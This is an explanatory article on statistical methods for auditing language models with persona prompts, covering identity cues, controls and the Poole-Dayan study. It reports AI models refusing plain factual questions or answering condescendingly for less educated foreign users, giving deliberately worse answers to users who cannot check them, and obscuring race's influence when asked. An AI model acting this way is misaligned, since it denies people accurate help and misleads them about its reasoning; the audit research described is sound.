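# Statistical pitfalls in auditing language models with persona prompts

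## What a persona audit is and what such audits have reported

In a persona audit, an experimenter gives a large language model the same request several times, varies the information it receives about the person asking, and compares the responses. That information, called the persona cue, may be a first name, a stated identity, a dialect, a record of earlier conversation or a short biography. Researchers use these audits to learn whether a model answers less accurately, refuses more often or gives different advice depending on who seems to be asking. This matters in practice because some commercial assistants store facts about their users and carry them from one conversation to the next.

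*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) contains a minimal example of a persona audit, in which Claude 3 Opus, a model Anthropic released in 2024, received the same question after two different biographies. The question was on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs. In one biography, Dr. Sharon Williams introduces herself as a neuroscientist from Boston with a Harvard doctorate. In the other, Alexei says he comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and likes fishing and old cars. The model gave the neuroscientist the correct answer. It told Alexei that this was a personal medical matter for a doctor and offered to talk about his interests instead. The difference could come from the biography or from chance, because a model's answers can vary from one run to the next. Most of the statistical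 work in an audit goes into telling these two explanations apart.

### Describing the user, and personalization the user wants

Researchers also use the word "persona" for a different kind of prompt. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, from personalization, where it belongs to the user. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), an example of role-playing, the prompt told models to simulate a thoughtful woman answering a survey about abortion. Answering in character is a success in role-playing but a failure in a persona audit, because a user who left school early still wants the right answer to a science question. Models sometimes confuse the two, and some of Claude's replies to the less educated foreign user were in broken English, as if Claude had been told to play that user.

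Persona audits also differ from the older and larger body of research on bias in language models. Most of that research tests how models treat third parties, for instance whether a model ranks one job applicant's résumé above another's. Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* that these tests leave out the user. They argue that a model could pass all of them and still give worse medical advice to users whose messages suggest low status.

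A chatbot can treat users differently without treating them unfairly. *Stereotype or Personalization?* (Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a high school student who asks a chatbot which universities to consider. If she says she is Black, the chatbot recommends historically Black colleges, which may well be why she mentioned her race. The recommendations also shift if she mentions only that she volunteers with an organization serving Black communities, although she gave no sign of wanting that. When asked afterwards whether race had played a part, the chatbots tended to obscure its influence. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, an OpenAI study (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), notes that nobody can reliably infer a person's demographic group from a name, which is a reason to ignore names, but that tailoring answers to likely preferences may serve users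 better on average.

Audits that use factual questions avoid most of this difficulty. The correct answer to a chemistry question does not depend on who asks it, so a lower score for one kind of user is hard to defend as personalization. But multiple-choice exam questions are a small and rather atypical part of what people ask chatbots.

### From job applications to biographies

The method comes from research on hiring. Economists had long measured discrimination by sending matched pairs of actors to job interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was for. Bertrand and Mullainathan used fictitious résumés instead in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). In 2001 and 2002 they sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, usually four to an advertisement. They took distinctively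 White and distinctively African-American names from Massachusetts birth records and checked with people in Chicago that the names conveyed the intended race. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with White names and 6.45% of those with African-American names. Because the names were assigned to résumés at random, the gap of 3.20 percentage points is attributable to the names.

These figures, with 2,435 résumés on each side, are convenient for introducing the statistical terms that audits rely on.

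- The **standard error** of an estimate is the typical amount by which it would vary if researchers repeated the whole experiment. For the callback gap it is about 0.78 percentage points.
- A **confidence interval** is a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. Here it runs from about 1.7 to 4.7 points.
- The **p-value** is the probability of a gap at least this large if the names in fact made no difference. Here it is about 0.00004. It is not the probability that the names made no difference, though readers often take it for that.
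- The **odds** of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and an **odds ratio** divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. White names had 1.55 times the odds of a callback. The plain ratio of the two rates is 1.50, and the two measures lie close together only when the event is rare.

Audits of language models often obtain their p-values from a chi-square test, which compares the counts in each group with the counts expected if the groups did not differ. The standard test assumes that observations are independent. Bertrand and Mullainathan also made this assumption, then checked that their result held when they allowed callbacks from the same employer, or to the same first name, to be correlated.

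The practice of changing the name on a request to a chatbot comes directly from this design, and Eloundou and colleagues cite the résumé study as their precedent. The use of biographies came from research on sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues studied a form of sycophancy they called sandbagging, in which a model gives worse answers to a user who appears unable to check them. According to *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024), Perez and colleagues placed biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users before questions from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and reported more wrong answers for the uneducated users.

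### The Poole-Dayan study

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, all then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tried to fill the gaps they saw in that experiment. Perez and colleagues had used one set of questions and one trait, had tested models that were not publicly available, and had not reported how the models scored without any biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues first released their study in June 2024 and published a revised version in March 2026 in the proceedings of AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, in versions from early 2024. Newer models have superseded all three, so the results are weak evidence about the assistants people use now. The study is useful here because its method is simple, fully described and typical of the field.

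The researchers used all 817 questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. Each prompt was a biography followed by a multiple-choice question, and the control was the question alone. A brief system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) told the model to pick one of the answer choices and nothing else. It gave no guidance on whether to consider the biography. The researchers ran every experiment four times at each model's default settings, under which answers vary somewhat between runs. They marked each response as correct, incorrect or refused, counting it as refused if the model endorsed none of the choices.

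To vary education and English proficiency, the researchers had GPT-4 write first-person paragraphs about someone "very educated" or "very uneducated", adding "and speaks poor English" for non-native speakers. They also adapted the neuroscientist from Perez and colleagues. Besides her and Alexei, the set includes Anika Patel, an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes in halting English, and Jimmy, a Texan who "didn't get much schoolin'" and whittles wood. To vary country of origin, they took biographies of real doctoral students from university websites, anonymized them, and made a male and a female version for each of the United States, Iran and China. They found no suitable biographies of less educated people online, so they generated six counterparts. Four more biographies varied education and country but kept hobbies and other details the same within each pair.

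The researchers compared each biography with the control using chi-square tests and marked differences with one, two or three asterisks for p-values below 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. The usual threshold in most fields is 0.05, so a single asterisk in their tables is weaker evidence than many readers will assume.

On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower than the control for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers. On SciQ, Claude's accuracy fell clearly for less educated users, while GPT-4's slight decline was not significant. Llama's accuracy fell only for the less educated user who was also a non-native speaker, and that drop was significant only at the 0.1 level. The largest drops were for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers, which the researchers describe as a compounding of the two effects.

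The four biographies that isolate education allow a closer look. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Biography | GPT-4, TruthfulQA | GPT-4, SciQ | Llama 3, TruthfulQA | Llama 3, SciQ | Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | Claude 3 Opus, SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 81.00 | 96.17 | 44.11 | 88.70 | 78.17 | 95.60 |
| US, high education | 79.93 | 95.40 | 48.47 | 67.44 | 76.50 | 94.10 |
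| Iran, high education | 80.42 | 96.00 | 48.35 | 76.98 | 77.36 | 94.80 |
| US, low education | 79.07 | 96.20 | 45.65 | 74.27 | 74.05 | 91.70 |
| Iran, low education | 80.17 | 95.40 | 50.06 | 66.03 | 66.22 | 69.30 |

The most striking result in the study is that Claude 3 Opus's SciQ score fell 26 points for the less educated Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant difference anywhere in the table, although it had shown one on TruthfulQA with the other biographies. Llama 3 did worse on SciQ with every biography than without one, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. On TruthfulQA it mostly did better with a biography. The claim that models underperform for less educated users therefore fits Claude 3 Opus well, but fits only some of the results for GPT-4 and Llama 3.

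Country of origin mattered mainly in combination with education. For the highly educated personas, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences between countries. Claude scored lower for the Iranian students on both TruthfulQA and SciQ, but scored higher than the control for the Chinese students on TruthfulQA (82.19% for the man and 81.03% for the woman, against 78.17%). For the less educated personas, Claude's accuracy on SciQ dropped to about 80% for Iran, 83 to 85% for China, and about 92% for the United States.

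The refusals are even more concentrated. Claude refused 10.9% of the questions from less educated foreign users, against 3.61% in the control, an odds ratio of about 3.3. The rate was 3.01% for the less educated American and 3.77% for the highly educated foreigner, so neither trait alone raised it noticeably. GPT-4 refused almost nothing under any biography, and Llama 3 refused slightly less for these users than in the control. The researchers read the refusals by hand and judged 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users condescending, patronizing or mocking, against under 1% for highly educated users and for the other models. They also found that Claude withheld answers from less educated users from Iran or Russia on certain topics, including nuclear power, reproductive anatomy, drugs and Judaism.

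Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people do not usually open a conversation with their life story, and they consider ChatGPT's memory feature the closest real counterpart. They also acknowledge testing only in English, with three models and a handful of countries. In the 2024 version they concede that their generated biographies are caricatured and may exaggerate the results. In the 2026 version they add that performance did not differ systematically between biographies based on real text and synthetic ones. This is somewhat reassuring, but all the real biographies came from doctoral students, so the comparison does not cover Jimmy and Alexei, the personas that look like caricatures.

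### What other audits have reported

Results from other audits vary considerably. Eloundou and colleagues varied users' names across millions of ChatGPT interactions. They found no significant differences in response quality by gender or race, and harmful gender stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of response pairs overall. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) put career-advice questions to GPT-4 and a LLaMA model under eight identities and recorded no refusals, only differences in tone. Abeliuk and colleagues tested Chilean names that signal social status. Most effects were small, but in employment advice GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to users with high-status names, and Qwen-2.5 to users with low-status names.

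Audits of recent models still use biographies. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a September audit on political topics, found that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 72% of prompts about abortion and GPT-6 Luna refused 17%. In the Llama models it tested, the user's ideology and race shifted refusal rates by 8 to 17 percentage points, while education, age and gender shifted them by only 2 to 6. Audits disagree partly because they use different models and questions, and partly because they use different cues. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau et al., 2026) found that names, dialect, past dialogue and stated identity do not lead to the same conclusions.

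### Three levels of claim

Results like these can support claims that vary widely in scope. The narrowest is that **these texts change the answers**, for example that placing Alexei's paragraph before these questions lowers this model's score. An audit can establish this with enough questions and repeated runs.

A stronger claim is that **the model treats this group differently**, where the group might be people with little schooling. Alexei's paragraph conveys little schooling, but also a nationality, a village, a way of writing and a fondness for fishing, and any of these could cause the difference. Supporting this claim requires many biographies that share the trait and differ in the rest. Even then, the claim is about users as the model perceives them. Abeliuk and colleagues write that their own study concerns "a perceived user, not a ground-truth group".

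Most readers care about the claim that **the model treats real members of the group differently** when they use it in their own words and for their own purposes. Only evidence from real users bears directly on that claim. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested real employers and still noted that they had assigned names, not race, so their results might not represent the average African-American applicant, who may not have such a distinctive name. Summaries of persona audits are often less careful. MIT Media Lab's public page about the Poole-Dayan study states that leading models "perform worse for users" who know less English, have had less schooling or come from outside the United States, but the paper says that measuring harms to actual users is outside its scope.

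## How prompt wording and the choice of identity cue change the result

To test whether a model treats a group of users differently, an auditor needs a prompt that indicates which group the user belongs to. The auditor chooses the type of cue, its wording, whether it goes in the system prompt or the user's message, and whether the model answers in one word or writes freely. Most auditors make each choice once and report one result. Two large studies from 2026 varied these choices, and in both, the conclusion about bias often depended on the cue.

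### Four cues for the same group

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau and colleagues sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2, a leading model of late 2025. The prompts asked for advice on whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to request, and whether the way the user had been treated was illegal. The researchers chose questions whose correct answer does not depend on race or gender, and told the models to reply only with "Yes", "No" or a number.

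They then put the same questions to the models with different cues. For names, a memory note above the question gave the user's first name, such as Tyrone, from one of three published lists. For stated identity, the note described the user, for example as a Black male. For dialect, a model translated the question itself into African American Vernacular English, changing "I have had" to "I done had", for example, and a native speaker checked the translations. For conversation history, the prompt began with an earlier exchange between a chatbot and a real American whose race and gender were recorded.

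Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue moved the model's answer to each question from its answer without a cue, then correlated these shifts across questions. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the type of cue was the same, while the shifts for users of one race correlated at about 0.66 across different types of cue. The form of the cue therefore mattered more than the race it conveyed. Shifts from different lists of names correlated almost perfectly (0.99), and shifts from names correlated fairly well with those from stated identity (0.84). Shifts from dialect had the lowest correlation with those from the other cues (0.49).

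Some of this gap may come from how the correlations are calculated. Every shift is measured from the same no-cue answers, so random error in those answers enters every shift and raises the correlations. The figures for Black names also average a hundred names per question, while the dialect figures use a single wording, so the dialect figures contain more random error, which lowers their correlations. The findings on bias do not depend on this calculation.

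Tonneau and colleagues divided the average outcome for Black users by the average outcome for White users, separately for each cue, in nine combinations of three tasks and three models. In eight of the nine, at least two cues showed effects in opposite directions, with confidence intervals that did not overlap. The same was true in eight of nine combinations for gender. They then compared each cue with the majority result across cues in the same combination. Individual cues differed from the majority in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. For race, dialect differed in six of the nine combinations and conversation history in five, but names rarely did.

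Tonneau and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that an audit with one cue would get the direction of the difference wrong in a quarter to a third of cases. They sorted results into three classes, including parity, so a cue that shows no difference where most cues show one also counts as disagreeing. The majority is also an imperfect standard, because three of the cues in each cell are lists of names that behave almost identically, which helps names agree with the majority.

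The group differences are small. Across all nine race cells, the ratios range from 0.92 to 1.08. One of the eight gender reversals comes from GPT-5.2's salary advice, where every ratio lies between 0.999 and 1.007, a spread of roughly $700 on a salary of $90,000. With hundreds of thousands of prompts per cue, even differences this small can have narrow confidence intervals.

Adding a cue at all had a much larger effect. In a check on 150 questions per task, GPT-5.2 advised between 72% and 92% of users to seek medical care, depending on the cue, and its average salary recommendation ranged from $81,700 to $93,600. Across five runs of each prompt, the spread between cues was 5 to 18 times the variation between runs. When a cue moves answers by 20 percentage points and the groups differ by only a few, a slight difference in the cue's effect on each group is enough to reverse the sign of the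 gap between them.

### What a cue carries besides identity

Tonneau and colleagues propose two reasons why different cues give different results. The first is that cues differ in how strongly they signal the group. To measure this, they showed each model the same prompts and asked it to guess the user's race, with "Unknown" as a permitted answer. The second is that a cue also changes other features of the prompt, such as its length or reading level. They measured reading level with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which converts the length of words and sentences into a US school grade.

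| Cue | Llama 3.1 inferred a Black user | GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user | OLMo 2 inferred a Black user | Average words in prompt | Average reading grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 42 | 6.1 |
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% | 49 | 7.7 |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | 0% | 48 | 7.2–7.3 |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% | 42 | 5.4 |
| Conversation history | 0.1–1.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 182–288 | 10.6–11.2 |

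The percentages are shares of the prompts with a Black cue, and the ranges cover different lists of names or collections of conversations. The models reliably inferred the intended identity only when the prompt stated it. GPT-5.2 inferred a Black user from 35.6% of prompts with names from one list and from 8.6% with names from another. If an audit that uses names finds no racial difference, the reason may therefore be that the model did not infer the user's race.

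Conversation histories hardly signaled race, yet they made prompts four to seven times as long and raised the reading level by about five grades. They also made the tone much more positive and polite, because they include the chatbot's replies. Names and stated identities added only a few words.

In regressions on all the prompts, reading level predicted the answer in all nine cells, and the race that the model had inferred predicted it in seven. The direction of the reading-level effect varied. Each additional grade was associated with a salary recommendation $400 higher from OLMo 2 but $254 lower from GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also recommended $1,239 more to users it inferred to be Black than to users it inferred to be White, while the race in the cue accounted for only $238. These are weak associations. In the regressions for Llama 3.1, all the predictors together explained less than 5% of the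 variation between answers to the same question.

OLMo 2 provides the clearest evidence that the two mechanisms are separate. It never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect produced the largest differences in its advice, including salary recommendations about 8% lower. Wording alone can apparently change the advice even when the model shows no sign of recognizing a group. As Tonneau and colleagues acknowledge, asking a model to guess is an imperfect test of recognition, because its answer may not reflect what influences its advice.

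Another weakness of the dialect comparison is that its Black users write in African American Vernacular English, while its "White" users are the prompts without a cue. The dialect ratio therefore includes the whole effect of rewriting the question. In the name comparison, both groups have names, so the ratio largely cancels the effect of adding one. The researchers defend the dialect comparison on the grounds that Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 treat an unmarked user as White by default. GPT-5.2 does not, so the comparison is harder to defend for that model.

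### Why cues can agree on the answers and disagree about bias

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, collected 10.5 million responses from seven models, including GPT-4o mini and models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They tested six cues: a name and a stated identity, each in the system prompt or the user message, and conversation histories written by real people or by a model. Each persona had one defining trait: a gender, an age, or a race or ethnicity. For names and stated identities, they wrote five phrasings per cue, such as "My name is" and "I am called".

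The 1,666 questions covered eight tasks. Some asked for medical, legal or salary advice, as in the study by Tonneau and colleagues. Others asked the models to check medical claims, write about political issues, or judge whether the author of a Reddit post had behaved badly. Eight tasks and three traits give 24 combinations, and for each cue the researchers counted how many showed a significant difference between personas.

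An identity stated in the user message gave significant differences in 20 of the 24 combinations, and a name in the system prompt gave them in one. Human conversation histories, which Weeber and colleagues consider the most realistic cue, gave them in nine. Another cue gave exactly the same differences in only two of those nine. In 12 of the 15 combinations where human histories gave no significant differences, at least one other cue did. The tests pool responses across models and questions, so these counts are more useful for comparing cues than for counting real effects.

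The identity cue also changed the direction of some differences. Conversation histories often produced higher scores for Black personas and lower scores for White ones, but stated identities did the opposite on the Reddit judgments and the political writing. Non-binary personas scored more than five points below male ones on some tasks, mainly when the prompt stated their gender. Names produced no gender differences, possibly because the only names available to represent non-binary users were unisex ones, which many men and women also have.

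Even so, answers under the six cues correlated very strongly, at between 0.91 and 0.96. Answers can correlate this strongly and still show different biases, because almost all the variation in such data comes from the questions. A constant difference between groups, which is what an audit looks for, hardly affects the correlation. Suppose a model recommends salaries from $40,000 to $200,000, depending on the job. Under one cue it recommends $1,000 more for women than for men, and under another $1,000 less. The jobs keep almost the same order under both cues, so the correlation is close to 1, but the two cues support opposite conclusions about women.

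The actual salary questions showed this pattern. Answers under every pair of cues correlated above 0.98, yet older personas received recommendations up to $5,000 higher when the prompt stated their age, but not under the other cues. Tonneau and colleagues report much lower correlations, partly because they first subtracted the no-cue answer, which removes most of the variation between questions and leaves the effect of the cue. A high correlation between raw answers is therefore no evidence that a finding about bias will carry over from one cue to another.

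These results matter for audits that use biographies. The first-person biographies used by Poole-Dayan and colleagues work much like an identity stated in the user message, which is the type of cue for which Weeber and colleagues found the most differences. Weeber and colleagues also warn that very explicit cues may lead researchers to overestimate how far models adapt to users. Some of the biographies combined several cues. For example, Anika Patel's included her name, her profession and halting English.

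### System prompt or user message

Weeber and colleagues found stronger effects when the cue was in the user message. They attribute this to the cue's later position, and suggest that a model may treat an identity the user volunteers as a request for personalization. A year earlier, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) had found the opposite in *Position is Power*, using six commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

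Neumann and colleagues identified the user by one of 50 labels, such as "Christian", "socialist" or "union leader", in either the system prompt or the user message. They asked the models to write 200 words about each of the 50 groups and scored each text for negative sentiment. For each group, they then took the gap between the most and least negative descriptions across all the user labels. This gap was generally wider when the label was in the system prompt, most of all for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model wrote that centrists serve to maintain economic inequality when the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, but described centrists in neutral terms when the user message did so.

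The two conditions differed in more than position. In the user message, the cue was only "I am" followed by the label. The system prompt identified the person the model was talking to and added an instruction to answer "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity". That instruction invites the model to adopt the user's presumed outlook, or even to play the user, and some responses did. Gemini 1.5 Pro, told in the system prompt that the user was Black, discussed organ transplants in an imitation of Black speech, and other models wrote as if they themselves had the user's chronic illness. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested role-playing in five open models and found that the format of the role instruction and the way it conveyed identity both changed how stereotyped the answers were.

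Weeber and colleagues used more closely matched wording, such as "The user is" in the system prompt and "I am" in the user message, and gave no instruction about the identity. Their study is the better test of position, although most of their phrasings still change from the third person to the first. One phrasing, "You are talking to a … person", was the same in both places. Comparing the results for that phrasing alone would isolate the effect of position, but the published results combine all five phrasings.

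The outcomes also differ, since Weeber and colleagues mostly measured the advice or accuracy that a persona received, while Neumann and colleagues measured sentiment about third parties. The gap between the two most extreme of some 50 scores also grows with any variability, including random variation unrelated to the audience. The only model that both teams tested was GPT-4o mini, in the same version. Neumann and colleagues found that position had almost no effect on its descriptions when the prompt stated the identity (a difference of −0.003, compared with 0.335 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet). The two studies therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest, and neither establishes a general rule about which position produces more bias.

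### Rewording the request

Rewording the request while keeping the cue and its position fixed can also change the result, though an early study found this to be a fairly minor problem. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) asked Anthropic's Claude 2.0 to make 70 kinds of yes-or-no decision about a described person, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. The model favored women, non-binary people and non-white people over white men, and disfavored people over 60. The researchers then rewrote the requests in six ways, including a formal list, an emotional appeal and a sloppy message with typos. The differences kept the same direction in every version, but grew with the emotional wording and shrank with the formal list.

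This robustness covers only the style of the request. The rewrites left the demographic description in place, so they did not test whether different cues give the same result. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced labels for race and gender with names, the differences shrank considerably, and the one for Black people was no longer significant. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) made a similar substitution in decisions about third parties and found that names lowered the net bias of most models it tested. Tamkin and colleagues call sensitivity to small changes in prompts an unsolved problem. In their data, the differences varied about as much between writing styles as between instructions designed to reduce discrimination.

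Later studies are less reassuring. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) cites earlier work in which formatting alone changed a model's accuracy by up to 76 points, and questions whether bias scores describe the model or the prompt. According to *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (2026), superficial choices in building the prompt accounted for most of the variance in fairness scores, reversed some conclusions and changed the ranking of models. *Position* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received different fairness verdicts under different plausible protocols. Besides varying the wording, the study repeated a fixed set of prompts with five random seeds, which separates the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs.

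A common response is to have a model paraphrase each question several times and to average the results. Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Say It Another Way*, argue that averaging can hide the effects of wording, because effects in opposite directions cancel. Their method, AUGMENT, instead produces paraphrases that each make one kind of change: swapping prepositions, substituting synonyms, switching between active and passive voice, making the style formal, or rendering the text in African American English. Software then checks whether each paraphrase follows the instruction, keeps the meaning and sounds like something a person would write. If no paraphrase passes, AUGMENT keeps the original sentence.

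The researchers tested nine models on BBQ, a set of questions that test for social stereotypes, and MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. For Llama 3 8B on BBQ, formal style raised accuracy by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%, but the controlled paraphrases together changed it by only 0.12%. On MMLU's global facts questions, ordinary paraphrasing appeared to improve Gemma 3 12B's accuracy by 2.44%, while formal style reduced it by 4.44%. Real users differ in dialect and formality, so the paraphrases that vary these are the most relevant to persona audits.

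AUGMENT's reliability depends on how well its software checks the paraphrases. Chataigner and colleagues compared the software's decisions with human judgments of 4,452 paraphrases. Of those the software accepted, 93% were valid for formal style, but only 43% for changes between active and passive voice. This casts doubt on one of their most striking results, a fall of nearly 12% in Gemma's accuracy on abstract algebra after a change of voice, because some of the reworded questions may no longer have been equivalent to the originals. The annotators of the African American English paraphrases also had no formal expertise in the dialect. The method is a clear improvement on uncontrolled paraphrasing, but auditors who use it should still have competent speakers read the paraphrases.

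One-word answers are easy to compare and don't need a second model to grade free text, but they conceal differences in tone, explanation and willingness to answer. Neumann and colleagues told the models not to refuse, so their study could not have detected the kind of selective refusal that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found in Claude 3 Opus. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* found differences only in tone, which a yes-or-no format would have missed.

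It is unclear whether open-ended answers show more or less bias. In the study by Weeber and colleagues, the only open-ended task was writing about political issues. Significant differences appeared in 3 of its 18 combinations of cue and trait, compared with 11 of 18 for the Reddit judgments. But the yes-or-no questions on politics also gave 3 of 18. The low figure for the writing task could reflect the topic, the format or the small number of questions (166).

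### Whether different cues should agree at all

Abeliuk and colleagues treat names, writing style and stated identity as distinct types of signal, which differ in how explicit and informative they are, so "inconsistency across them is expected". Clinical trials of two different drugs can likewise find different effects without contradicting each other. Abeliuk and colleagues also defend cues that mix several traits. A Chilean surname conveys ethnicity and class together, and separating the two would make the experiment cleaner but less realistic. They therefore recommend interpreting an effect of names as a response to all the traits the names convey.

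This defense works for the narrowest claim, that particular texts change a model's answers. It does not support the claim that the model treats a group differently. Making that claim from names alone assumes that other signals of the same group would lead to a similar result, and Tonneau and colleagues show that this assumption often fails. If the cues are different treatments, the conclusion has to name the treatment, for example that the model gives different legal advice to users with these names, or to users who write in this dialect.

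The results are also less consistent than the framework predicts. Abeliuk and colleagues expect explicit and richly informative cues to have stronger and more consistent effects. Weeber and colleagues found many differences when the user message stated an identity, which fits this expectation. The dialect results do not fit, because the effects were large even though the models seldom recognized the group. A difference in cue strength also cannot explain a change of direction, since a weaker signal of the same trait should produce a smaller effect with the same sign. When the sign changes, either something else in the cue affects the response or the model responds differently to an inferred identity than to a stated one.

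Tonneau and colleagues point out that realistic prompts make the effect of identity harder to isolate. A bare label changes little besides the stated identity, but few users introduce themselves that way. A real conversation history is natural, but it also differs in length, tone and subject. Abeliuk and colleagues recommend varying several signals independently to separate their effects. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compares two types of cue, dialect and declared identity, for Black, Singaporean and White users, on four topics and two models.

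### A procedure for choosing and reporting cues

Weeber et al. and Tonneau et al. both recommend using several cues instead of one, and the other studies suggest how to choose and present them. An audit meant to support a claim about a group can proceed as follows.

1. List the signals that real members of the group give when they use the product, and choose at least three types. Human conversation histories are the most natural where they exist. A stated identity is worth including even if few users would write it, because it is the one cue that models reliably recognize.

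2. Examine the cues before the main experiment. Ask each model to infer the group from each cue, with "unknown" as an option, and record the length, reading level and tone of the prompts. For conversation histories, record the topic too, since it can influence the advice by itself.

3. Put the cue where the product would put it. To study position, place an identical sentence in the system prompt and in the user message, and add no instruction to answer in keeping with the identity.

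4. Write about five phrasings of each cue, and reword the questions in several controlled ways. Have people check that the meaning has survived, including speakers of any dialect involved. Keep the results for each kind of rewording separate until it is clear that they do not cancel out.

5. Repeat a fixed set of prompts several times without changing a word. The spread of these runs shows how much of the variation between phrasings is chance.

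6. Match the form of the answer to the claim. Yes-or-no answers suit a claim about what the model recommends, while a claim about tone or refusals requires free responses.

7. Report the difference between groups for each cue, with its confidence interval, and give the range across cues instead of a single pooled figure. For Llama 3.1's legal advice in the study by Tonneau and colleagues, this would mean stating that the Black-to-White ratio ran from 0.95 to 1.00 over eight cues, and that one of the eight disagreed with the majority.

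## Choosing a control and enough biographies

After choosing a type of cue, an auditor has to decide what to compare it with and how many different texts should represent each group. Both decisions matter most when the cue is a biography, because it contains many details besides the trait under study.

### What the bare question controls for

Poole-Dayan and colleagues used the bare question as their control. A prompt from a less educated user described someone with little schooling and also put a paragraph of text before the question, so either difference could explain a lower score.

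Unrelated text alone can lower a model's accuracy. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) placed irrelevant sentences of about 12 tokens (words or word fragments) and encyclopedia paragraphs of about 100 tokens before factual prompts given to five open models. Placing "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" reduced support for "Berlin", even though the added sentence contains no rival answer.

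Longer passages can have large effects on recent models. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a passage of Shakespeare placed before olympiad mathematics problems reduced the accuracy of gpt-oss-120b from 73.8% to 64.0% and that of Qwen3.5-27B from 74.5% to 67.8%. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports losses even when the filler was blank space, though some scores rose. Its inputs ran to thousands of tokens, far more than any biography. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), by contrast, shuffled passages from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein* left most models' accuracy almost unchanged, while GPT-4o mini's fell by about 10%, with wide variation between measurements. An auditor therefore cannot subtract a standard figure for the effect of added text, and has to measure the effect on the same model and questions.

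The bare question is still the right control for some purposes. A company deciding whether its assistant should see stored facts about users wants to know the whole effect of adding them. But a comparison with the bare question cannot support a claim that the model answers worse because the user had little schooling.

### Alternatives to the bare question

| Control | What the comparison measures | Main weakness |
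|---|---|---|
| Bare question | Everything the biography adds | Mixes identity with the effect of extra text |
| Irrelevant passage of equal length | The effect of describing this user, beyond extra text | Any personal description might have the same effect |
| Neutral biography of equal length | The effect of this user's traits, beyond having a biography | No biography is completely neutral |
| Matched biography differing in one trait | The effect of that trait within that text | The effect may differ in another text |

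*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, shows why it helps to use more than one of these controls. It measured how often 14 models agreed with a user when they should have corrected or qualified the claim. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised this rate by 6.97 percentage points compared with no context. A conversation with a persona also raised it, even when the persona was not the user's, so the user's identity does not explain all of the increase. Length does not explain it, because a long generic text lowered the rate slightly. The researchers could not have separated these explanations with only an empty control.

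Neutral biographies are hard to write. A name, a job or a hobby suggests a class, a gender or a level of schooling, and the model may still assume these traits when such details are left out. Neutral texts may also differ in their effects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which had models play historical figures, compared facts about the right figure with two sets of neutral encyclopedia material. On the study's main measure, the biographical facts scored +1.18, verbatim Wikipedia −0.16 and Wikipedia-style text written by a GPT model −2.24. The gap between the two neutral sets (2.08) was larger than the gap between the biographical facts and verbatim Wikipedia (1.34). An audit that relies on neutral text should therefore use several different texts.

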